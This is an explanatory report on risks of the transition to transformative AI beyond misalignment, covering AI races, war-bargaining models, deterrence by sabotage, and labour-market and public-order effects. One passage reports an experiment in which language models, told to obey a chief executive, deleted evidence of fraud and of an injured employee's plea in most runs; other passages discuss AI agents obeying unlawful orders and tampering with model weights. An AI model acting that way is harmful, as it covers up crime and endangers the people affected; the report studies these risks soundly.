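# Risks of the transition to transformative AI apart from misalignment, and the protection of key people and institutions

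## What are transition risks, and why would aligned AI not remove them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by automating scientific research. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy used the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution (Muehlhauser, *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*). The comparison is loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would look like, even for a concrete candidate such as AI that outperforms people in a wide range of jobs.

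AI could cause such a large change by taking over the work of invention. Ploughs and steam engines let people produce more, but people still had to think of the next improvement and put it into practice. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes a feedback loop that begins if AI does that work instead. Companies can copy a capable system as often as their hardware allows, and once the copies do AI research, they help to build better systems, which then do the research even better. A rapid rise in capability through this loop is called an intelligence explosion.

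As of December 2026, AI is already speeding up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has sped up progress at the developer Anthropic to about 1.7 times the historical pace. They expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that other mathematicians then verified the proof by computer.

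The transition is the period in which people build and adopt transformative AI, before new arrangements have settled. In this report, a transition risk is a risk of serious harm during that period that would remain even if every AI system were aligned. Much of the worry about the transition concerns a different risk, that AI escapes human control.

### What alignment leaves open

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or operators intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". Such a system can still make mistakes, and it can serve anyone, including a general or a fraudster. If all AI systems were aligned, their owners would have the same conflicts as before and far better means of pursuing them.

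*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that progress on alignment can make misuse easier. A misaligned AI powerful enough to dominate humanity may do so for its own ends, but if the AI is aligned, whoever controls it can use it to dominate humanity, openly or by manipulating people into accepting new leaders. Such misuse requires a good deal of alignment, because nobody can build a dictatorship with a tool that does not reliably carry out instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, though some ways of aligning AI could in principle leave the danger of misuse unchanged.

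Defining alignment more broadly, so that an aligned system must act in the interest of humanity and refuse to help a tyrant, would not solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide what the interest of humanity is and train the system to serve it, and a developer with the skill to do that could train it to serve the developer instead. The narrower definition is useful because it separates the engineering question of whether people can make the system do what they intend from the political question of which people those should be.

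Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the US Supreme Court case *Trump v. United States*, imagined a president ordering Seal Team Six, a special-forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, replace the soldiers with AI agents. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse such an order and know that a court may punish them if they obey, but existing law places no such duty on an AI agent, and no court can meaningfully punish one. An agent trained only for loyalty might well carry out the unlawful order, and it would still count as aligned by the definition above.

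O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call such agents "AI henchmen". A henchman may obey the law most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but only because breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. They propose designing agents that are loyal within the law and refuse illegal instructions, above all in government. They expect resistance from the market, since every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to an owner who would like to break the law. Law-following agents would also not prevent harms that are legal. Two states can race each other into a war, or an industry can dismiss half its workers in a year, without any AI agent doing anything illegal.

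Aligned AI would also help here. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention that it could help monitor arms-control agreements and might let states make binding promises. But the people in charge of it would have to choose to use it that way.

### Karnofsky's list

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, lists such problems in the Cold Takes essay *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. He includes issues where handling the arrival of AI well or badly could make a large and lasting difference, because there would be little point in preparing for anything in particular if AI merely brought the same future sooner. The list starts with misalignment, followed by five other issues.

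Power imbalances are another risk. AI might pack hundreds of years of scientific progress into a few months, so a country only months ahead would have technology that is in effect centuries ahead. Karnofsky compares this to the few small European states that once took over much of the world. Rivals could agree in advance to share resources and territory, but Karnofsky does not know whether anyone could enforce such a deal. The opposite danger is that powerful AI spreads very widely before anyone has assessed it, in which case a person with basic training in biology might be able to kill millions.

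Early applications matter because AI will not become good at everything at once. If it becomes a powerful tool of persuasion before it does much for science, societies may enter the period of fastest change already unable to agree on facts. The speed of development is also a worry in itself, because people may adapt badly to rapid and radical change of any kind. Each company and government has a reason to hurry, so Karnofsky thinks slowing down would take agreements or regulation that bind them all.

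Karnofsky's remaining two items are new life forms and persistent policies and norms. The new life forms are AI systems that may deserve rights and "digital people", which are computer simulations of particular persons. Ordinary rules fit them poorly. For example, if someone can copy a voter a billion times, either the copying or the voting needs a limit. Persistent policies and norms are those likely to survive the upheaval because attitudes change more slowly than technology. A society might carry strong protections for animals, or indifference to them, into a technologically advanced future. Karnofsky also considers setting up stronger safety nets before mass unemployment arrives, but doubts that this would be easier than doing so afterwards.

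Power imbalances and speed are risks of the transition itself, since they do their damage while some are ahead of others and institutions are still catching up. Early applications also belong to the transition because they happen during it. New life forms and persistent norms mostly concern the world that follows, even though people may make the decisions about them during the transition. The boundary is imperfect, because a party that manufactured a billion loyal voters would be seizing power during the transition. The list has no separate item for coercion by governments, although a footnote raises the fear that a nationalised AI project would race ahead with little caution and provoke other countries into starting their own.

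### Misuse, misalignment and systemic effects

Karnofsky sorts by subject. Another common approach is to sort by cause, as the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) does. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. In misalignment, the system pursues something other than what people intended, even if their intentions were good. Systemic effects, such as mass unemployment, come from the way AI fits into an economy or a political system, and can arise without anyone intending them.

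Transition risks are the risks of misuse and systemic effects. Systemic risks are easy to overlook because nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual takeover by aligned AI. Every system does what its user wants, but competition pushes users to hand over more and more of their work and decisions. Eventually people no longer steer the institutions they depend on, though nobody chose that result.

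Classifications sometimes put the same harm in different categories. Grey and Segerie place concentration of power among the systemic effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, puts it under socioeconomic and environmental harm, along with the energy use of data centres. A leader's deliberate use of AI to take over a state would fit better under misuse.

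An experiment from January 2026 shows how far the classes can overlap. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 language models the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. The messages showed an employee finding evidence of fraud, going to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then, trapped and bleeding, writing to a colleague for help. The chief executive then asked the model to delete everything the employee had sent that day. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model, and the model deleted messages in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of those, it first reasoned explicitly about the evidence of crime. Seven models complied in every run and four in none. One of those four, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs.

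These are older models, and a single invented scenario cannot show how often anything similar would happen in a real company. Some models may also have recognised the test. The case still illustrates how hard such risks can be to classify. It is misuse, because a criminal is using an obedient tool. Rivasseau calls it an alignment failure, because no model should reason its way into a crime. Both descriptions fit because "what its developers or operators intend" covers two parties, and here the model did what the operator intended but presumably not what the developer intended. The risk is also systemic if companies come to prefer models that do not ask awkward questions.

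### Four sources of harm, and the people they make pivotal

Transition risks have four main sources: competition to build AI first, change too rapid for institutions to absorb, the concentration of power in a few hands, and state interest in the technology. All of them raise the importance of a small number of people and bodies. Large organisations can ordinarily survive the loss or corruption of almost any one employee. This is less true of frontier developers, the organisations that build the most capable models of their time, because there are few of them and a small team's choices in training a model carry over to every copy. A key person here is someone whose loss, coercion or corruption would seriously damage an AI project or its oversight.

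Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China, and two of them, being overtaken and stumbling into war, do not require misaligned AI. AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. It is also much harder to count than missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. Much then depends on the officials who judge how far ahead a rival is, the managers who decide whether a model is safe enough to use when waiting might mean falling behind, and the engineers who guard a developer's secrets. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a very advanced model built in the near future, and perhaps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Bribing one engineer might make that theft much easier. Competition can also make misalignment more dangerous. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*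 (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that leaders in a conflict will grant AI systems riskier permissions, which a misaligned system could exploit.

If AI brings rapid change, much will depend on public bodies. 80,000 Hours cites estimates that developers might run anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI able to replace an engineer. Even the middle of that range would be a shock to a labour market, and parliaments and courts would have to respond at their usual pace. The agencies that pay benefits or supervise banks would have to keep working throughout, and few of their staff may understand the technology well enough to anticipate its effects. Sceptics, whose case Rendall and colleagues also report, reply that even brilliant ideas change nothing until they have gone through procurement and production. If the sceptics are right, institutions will have more time to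 respond and will depend less on those few staff.

One check on concentrated power is that rulers and executives have always needed many people to carry out their wishes, and some of those people refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan give the example of a tax authority whose AI agents select political opponents for audit and leave no record of it. Human staff doing the same work would be possible witnesses. Once AI does the work, the check that thousands of subordinates used to provide, including against a coup, depends on whoever sets the AI's instructions and whoever has the right to inspect it.

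State interest follows from the other three. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance, or the survival of its own economy, is unlikely to leave it to private companies. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches human abilities. States can protect developers from foreign spies, but they can also threaten developers themselves, and the likely targets are the executives and senior researchers who could refuse an improper demand. Whether a refusal holds may depend on a court or legislature willing to back it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to pay for government AI agents only after tests have shown that the agents follow the law. Under such a rule, a lawless government would have reason to replace the officials who run the tests.

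## How could competition to build AI first cause harm?

A government that fears falling behind in AI will probably speed up its own programme, and its rival will then do the same for the same reason. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. AI makes the dilemma hard to escape because the same data centre can be used to design medicines or cyberweapons, and a government that wants only the medicines cannot easily prove it.

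People who favour racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, often picture the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates their reasoning with payoffs for two countries. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 2 when it could have had 3.

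Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing alone is worth less than it seems, because a hurried programme exposes the winner to accidents and war too, and that each country's choice influences the other's. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible.

### From fear to war

Fear alone does not explain why two governments would fight. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war destroys things both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives an example with two invented countries, Strongland and Weakville, in which Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war. Suppose that what they are fighting over is worth 1, and that war would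 do each country 0.1 of damage. Strongland can then expect 0.7 from a war and Weakville 0.1, so both would prefer any division that gives Strongland between 0.7 and 0.9. An explanation of war therefore needs a reason why they would fail to agree on one.

Rival states may be unable to find out how strong the other side is. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan knew more about both armies but could not use this knowledge to win concessions. Russia would have dismissed a boast, and a convincing explanation of the war plan would have spoiled the plan. A state with an AI-designed cyberweapon would face much the same problem, since demonstrating the weapon would help the rival defend against it.

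Even without secrets, a deal can fail if one side expects to grow much stronger, which is called the commitment problem. The declining state may be content with today's division, but it knows that its rival will demand more once it can. The rising state would promise restraint to avoid an attack while it is still weak, but no court can enforce that promise, and the state will have reason to break it once it is strong. The declining state may therefore decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

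Fearon stresses that the declining state may fear the peace it would have to accept later, rather than an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise not to do so would have been worthless, because once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had little choice but to give way. Fearon does not think this fear alone caused the First World War, but it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

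A large advantage for whoever strikes first creates a similar problem. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each can punish a betrayal the next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed has no next time. No agreement between states is safe if attacking instead of defending raises the chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of what is at stake. A cyberattack that disabled a rival's command systems might give an advantage of that size.

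### How fast is too fast?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) shows that these cases share one mechanism. When power shifts far and fast, the rising state cannot credibly promise the declining state enough to prevent war. A simple version of the model can be used to calculate how large the shift has to be to cause war.

Two states dispute something that yields benefits worth 1 in every period. The rising state can expect a share p1 of these benefits if war comes now, and p2 if it comes in the next period or later. War reduces each side's benefits by c per period. Each state values benefits one period away at d times the same benefits today, where d is less than 1.

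- If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 1 − p1 − c in every period.
- If it waits, the most that its rival can offer today is everything, which is worth 1.
- From the next period on, the rising state could get p2 − c by fighting and will not settle for less. That leaves at most 1 − p2 + c for the declining state.
- Averaged over time, with weight 1 − d on today and d on everything afterwards, waiting is worth at most (1 − d) + d(1 − p2 + c), or 1 − d·p2 + d·c.

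The declining state attacks if 1 − p1 − c > 1 − d·p2 + d·c, which simplifies to d·p2 − p1 > c + d·c. The left side grows with the shift in power, and the right side grows with the cost of war.

Suppose p1 is 0.4, d is 0.9 and c is 0.1. If p2 is 0.9, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.19, so the declining state attacks. If p2 is 0.6, the left side is 0.14, which is less than 0.19, so some deal still makes waiting worthwhile. The declining state attacks when p2 is above about 0.66.

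| Rising state's expected share | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What it gets from war now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 0.9 in one period | 0.28 | 0.50 | Attack |
| From 0.4 to 0.6 in one period | 0.55 | 0.50 | Peace is possible |
| From 0.4 to 0.9 in ten equal steps | 0.67 | 0.50 | Peace is possible |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. The first and last rows have the same total shift, but in the last row it takes ten periods. The rising state can therefore credibly leave its rival nearly everything until the shift is complete, which is worth more to the rival than a war. If the shift is sudden, the rising state can offer only one period of concessions. A period is roughly the time governments need to agree on concessions and deliver them, so if AI transformed a country's military strength within months, the whole shift might fall into one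 period.

These figures assume that the rising state gives away as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's original version, the rising state makes all the offers and keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. On the same scale of costs, the right side of the condition then falls from 0.19 to 0.01, and the declining state attacks even if p2 is only 0.6. The ten-step rise stays peaceful in both versions, but only narrowly in Fearon's.

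In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell is cautious about how well the model describes real wars. The model's condition requires a very large shift in power, and a state that is losing ground can usually offset some of it by spending more on arms. The best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power make their policies harder to reverse. Powell thinks we can learn little from this about places without strong institutions. In a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the fighting. Powell leaves open how important the mechanism is in practice. An intelligence explosion, if one happens, would produce a much larger and faster shift in power than most in history.

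In the same model, a rising state can also make itself safer by sharing or limiting the source of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers used to let their rivals take compensating territory for this reason. A country with a lead in AI could offer rivals access to its models or chips, but it would have to do so before the lead became decisive.

### Would the United States and China fight over AI?

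Rendall and colleagues begin by noting that the United States might not win a race to build AI first. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without attacking first. It also assumes that China would then accept American terms, or that the United States could disarm it without intolerable losses. Spies could also erase the lead before the United States had used it.

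A race could also provoke a war that neither country wanted. One fear is that AI will find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence so good that a rival's nuclear weapons no longer deter anyone. But Fearon argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to Rendall and colleagues, his reason is that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, p2 never gets close to 1, because no lead in AI would let one nuclear power dictate terms to another.

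Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis, or tempt it to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that they won't do this, but the Soviet Union built a partly automated system, "dead hand", and a weaker state that is falling behind might want one too.

Sarah Kreps, in the same Perry World House collection, thinks that most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows who is ahead, and concludes that faster development could make the world more stable. This is hard to reconcile with the worked example, where speed causes the war, but the two arguments concern different obstacles to a deal. Reaching AGI quickly might shorten this period of uncertainty, but it would also make a promise of restraint harder to believe. Which effect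 is larger depends on whether AGI gives one country a decisive advantage. Fearon's doubts about such an advantage support Kreps's conclusion.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race would also increase what is at stake in Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

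Much of this depends on whether China is racing at all. As of October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

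Evidence from public behaviour is weak, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside as no programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Still, if Rendall and colleagues are right, American policy could create the race used to justify it, because China might feel compelled to join once it believed the United States was racing.

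### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If two states cannot trust each other to hold back, each might threaten to stop the other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state should not try to dominate others through AI, because it must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

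They describe a ladder of possible measures:

- Spies read the messages of a developer's staff and steal its plans.
- Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data or the weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of a data centre.
- Missiles destroy the data centre.
- The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

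Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this is already the default situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the cost into the hundreds of billions, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. One of the easiest ways to attack a project is through the people who work on it, and past campaigns against nuclear programmes went as far as killing scientists.

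The threat works only if a rival's progress is visible. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or designing the next generation of AI. Nor can they show a small improvement in method, which might matter more than another thousand chips. Anthropic publishes a good deal about its models, yet independent forecasters can only estimate how much AI is speeding up its research. A foreign intelligence agency judging a secret project would know less. It would also have to decide how much progress is too much, which is hard because an AI project becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable.

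Hendrycks and colleagues want states to open their data centres to inspection, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether the site keeps to agreed limits. Inspection would help, but it requires some of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspection less reliable.

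The target must also expect to lose a great deal if its rival succeeds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists this among the premises of deterrence over superintelligence. China would have to believe that an American monopoly on superintelligence would remove the Communist Party from power or end China's standing as a great power. Otherwise, it would have little reason to run the risks of sabotage.

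Those risks include escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know exactly how the other would respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also value secret sabotage, because training runs often go wrong by themselves and an attack can pass for an accident. These aims conflict, because a government that mistakes an attack for an accident gets no warning from it, and one that expects secret attacks may blame its rival for an ordinary fault. If covert methods fail, the next steps are open attacks on a nuclear power's territory.

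In the worked example, cheap sabotage means a small c. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the right side of the condition falls from 0.19 to 0.038, and even a rise to 0.6 is enough to provoke an attack. This is partly the purpose, since a state that expects an attack has more reason to restrain itself. But states would also attack over smaller advances, which they would sometimes misjudge. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction may well discourage an open dash for dominance, but it looks much less reliable against gradual progress, which is how AI has mostly advanced so far.

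### Wars among smaller states

The great powers might also end up fighting each other over a war that others started. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, and six outside states are involved in the war in Sudan.

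The study divides the danger into four steps: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join on opposite sides, how often their involvement escalates, and how often they fail to de-escalate. Events during the Cold War never went through all four steps, although they sometimes came close. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other directly, and could deny responsibility for what their allies did. AI could cut the time for decisions to minutes, and fake recordings could make it harder to know what had happened. Autonomous weapons might make it harder for a great power to restrain an ally or deny responsibility for its actions.

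Small wars also intensify the larger competition because armies can use them to test weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Each success on a battlefield gives other armies a reason to hurry. Military skills also spread to criminals. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more, although the attacks had begun to increase before those reports. So far, human skills have spread this way, but knowledge of AI has not.

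The study estimates the direction of these effects but not their size, and it assumes that smaller states and armed groups will get very capable AI. It gives reasons to watch small wars more closely than most work on AI and war has done, but it does not show that they are nearly as dangerous as a direct confrontation between great powers.

### Haste, and proposals to slow down

Competition does harm even without a war, because those who take time to be careful can fall behind. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, warns in the Perry World House collection that rapid development is already leading to corner-cutting. A company that spends three more months on tests may lose customers to one that does not. Armies face similar pressure, since a force without AI may be no match for one that has it. They may therefore rely on systems that an enemy can trick, and Rendall and colleagues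 note extensive evidence that the most advanced models have this weakness.

How much risk people accept also depends on what they think they are competing for. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. By the time of the test, the war against Germany, the rival that had prompted the atomic project, was over. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Compton's limit and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat.

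A developer or country that slows down alone cannot make others do the same, so the least cautious competitor may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues add that even competitors who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

Some writers therefore want international limits on superintelligence, or a worldwide halt to the most advanced work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail. In one version, everyone would stop once tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking, but militaries want such abilities. Without a way to verify the halt, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret, and would continue too.

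Even if checking were possible, states would have to accept the monitoring it requires. Other proposals would put superintelligence under an international agency or concentrate advanced research in a single international project. Rendall and colleagues note that these plans face some of the obstacles that have long held up international control of atomic energy.

Rendall and colleagues think that cooperation on safety research might succeed where broader agreements fail, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States set a precedent during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, even though the two countries were aiming nuclear weapons at each other.

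## How could rapid change disrupt economies and public order?

AI could change a society faster than the society can respond, even without a race or war between countries. Developers release better models every few months. Legislatures take years to pass a law, and it often takes effect years after that. A student who begins a degree today will graduate into an economy shaped by models that do not exist yet. These delays do little harm when technology changes slowly, but when it changes quickly, courts and schools end up responding to conditions that no longer exist.

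*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the problem by imagining that the ideas and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test. The Second World War would last around seven months, and people would walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours, leaving President Kennedy 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

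People would still think and learn at their old speed, so rapid change would not just be the same history happening faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest picturing the century at its normal length, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The law also requires some delays. The US drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

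MacAskill and Moorhouse think an acceleration on this scale is likely. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times faster than the total done by humans. Once AI does about as much of the work as humans do, overall research should speed up sharply. They expect the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where progress depends on slow experiments, as in drug development. The twentieth century is therefore an imperfect guide, since many of the inventions that transformed it were physical. Societies may have to adapt to a large amount of new software well before they get new medicines.

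### A law and a forecast

The European Union's AI Act shows how much slower regulation already is than AI development. Its strictest duties for companies apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed those duties. Meanwhile, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI research to an earlier date.

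| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| August 2026 | Original start of most high-risk duties |
| Some time in 2027 | AI can probably replace the best human AI researchers (forecast) |
| December 2027 | New start of the first high-risk duties |
| August 2028 | New start of the remaining high-risk duties |

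Lifland and colleagues use "replace" to mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. If they are right, this will probably happen before companies have to comply with any of the high-risk duties.

The forecast could easily be wrong. It relies on an estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR, the organisation that made the estimate and measures AI capabilities, would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. The forecast has also changed a lot in a short time. As recently as August, even the most bullish of the forecasters gave only a 50% chance of such AI before 2029. Such shifts are a problem for lawmakers too, because a timetable that looked reasonable when they negotiated it may look far too slow a few months later.

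Slowness is also partly a choice, because the EU can change its rules fairly quickly when enough governments and companies want it to. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect about eight months later.

### Are young people losing jobs to AI?

If AI is disrupting labour markets, young people are likely to feel the effects first. Much of what they offer an employer is textbook knowledge, which language models also have, while older colleagues have experience that nobody has written down.

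*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence, using records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The same calculation for July 2025 gives a gap of 15%.

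Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these figures do not prove that AI is the cause. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which include few very small firms. High interest rates are another possible explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found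 similar falls in hiring in the United States and Britain.

French employers have also become more reluctant to hire young people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for France's central bank, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in their total number of employees.

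In November 2026, however, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, which had also occurred in jobs with little exposure to AI (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) shows that the downturn is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly do work such as serving in shops and restaurants, which language models cannot take over.

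Yet the Bank of Canada found a pattern much like the American one. Unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while workers in those occupations were about as likely as others to lose or leave a job. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers was 13.9 percentage points in 2025, compared with 2.2 points between 2015 and 2019. The bank's researchers cautioned that AI alone may not explain the change.

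Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs, so they could find a gap even when youth employment was rising overall. Statistics Canada looked at the whole decline in youth hiring, much of which has causes other than AI. The French figures count employees of all ages, so a firm that hires fewer graduates but also loses fewer people can stay the same size. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in exposed occupations, but nobody yet knows by how much, and none of these studies shows mass unemployment.

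A fall in hiring is harder for governments to deal with than mass dismissals. Unemployment insurance generally covers people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never found one may get nothing. Rules on mass redundancies do not apply when a firm stops recruiting. Employers who train few beginners now will also have few experienced staff in ten years, when governments and companies will need such people to check what AI systems do.

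### Opposition to data centres

Public resistance to AI is most organised where companies want to build data centres. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

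The growth then slowed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, and 843 groups, in the second quarter. The project totals include both cancellations and projects that may only be delayed. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites a different tracker, Relae, which counted only cancellations. It found 16, worth an estimated $64 billion, compared with 7 cancellations a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16, and developers withdrew the other 5.

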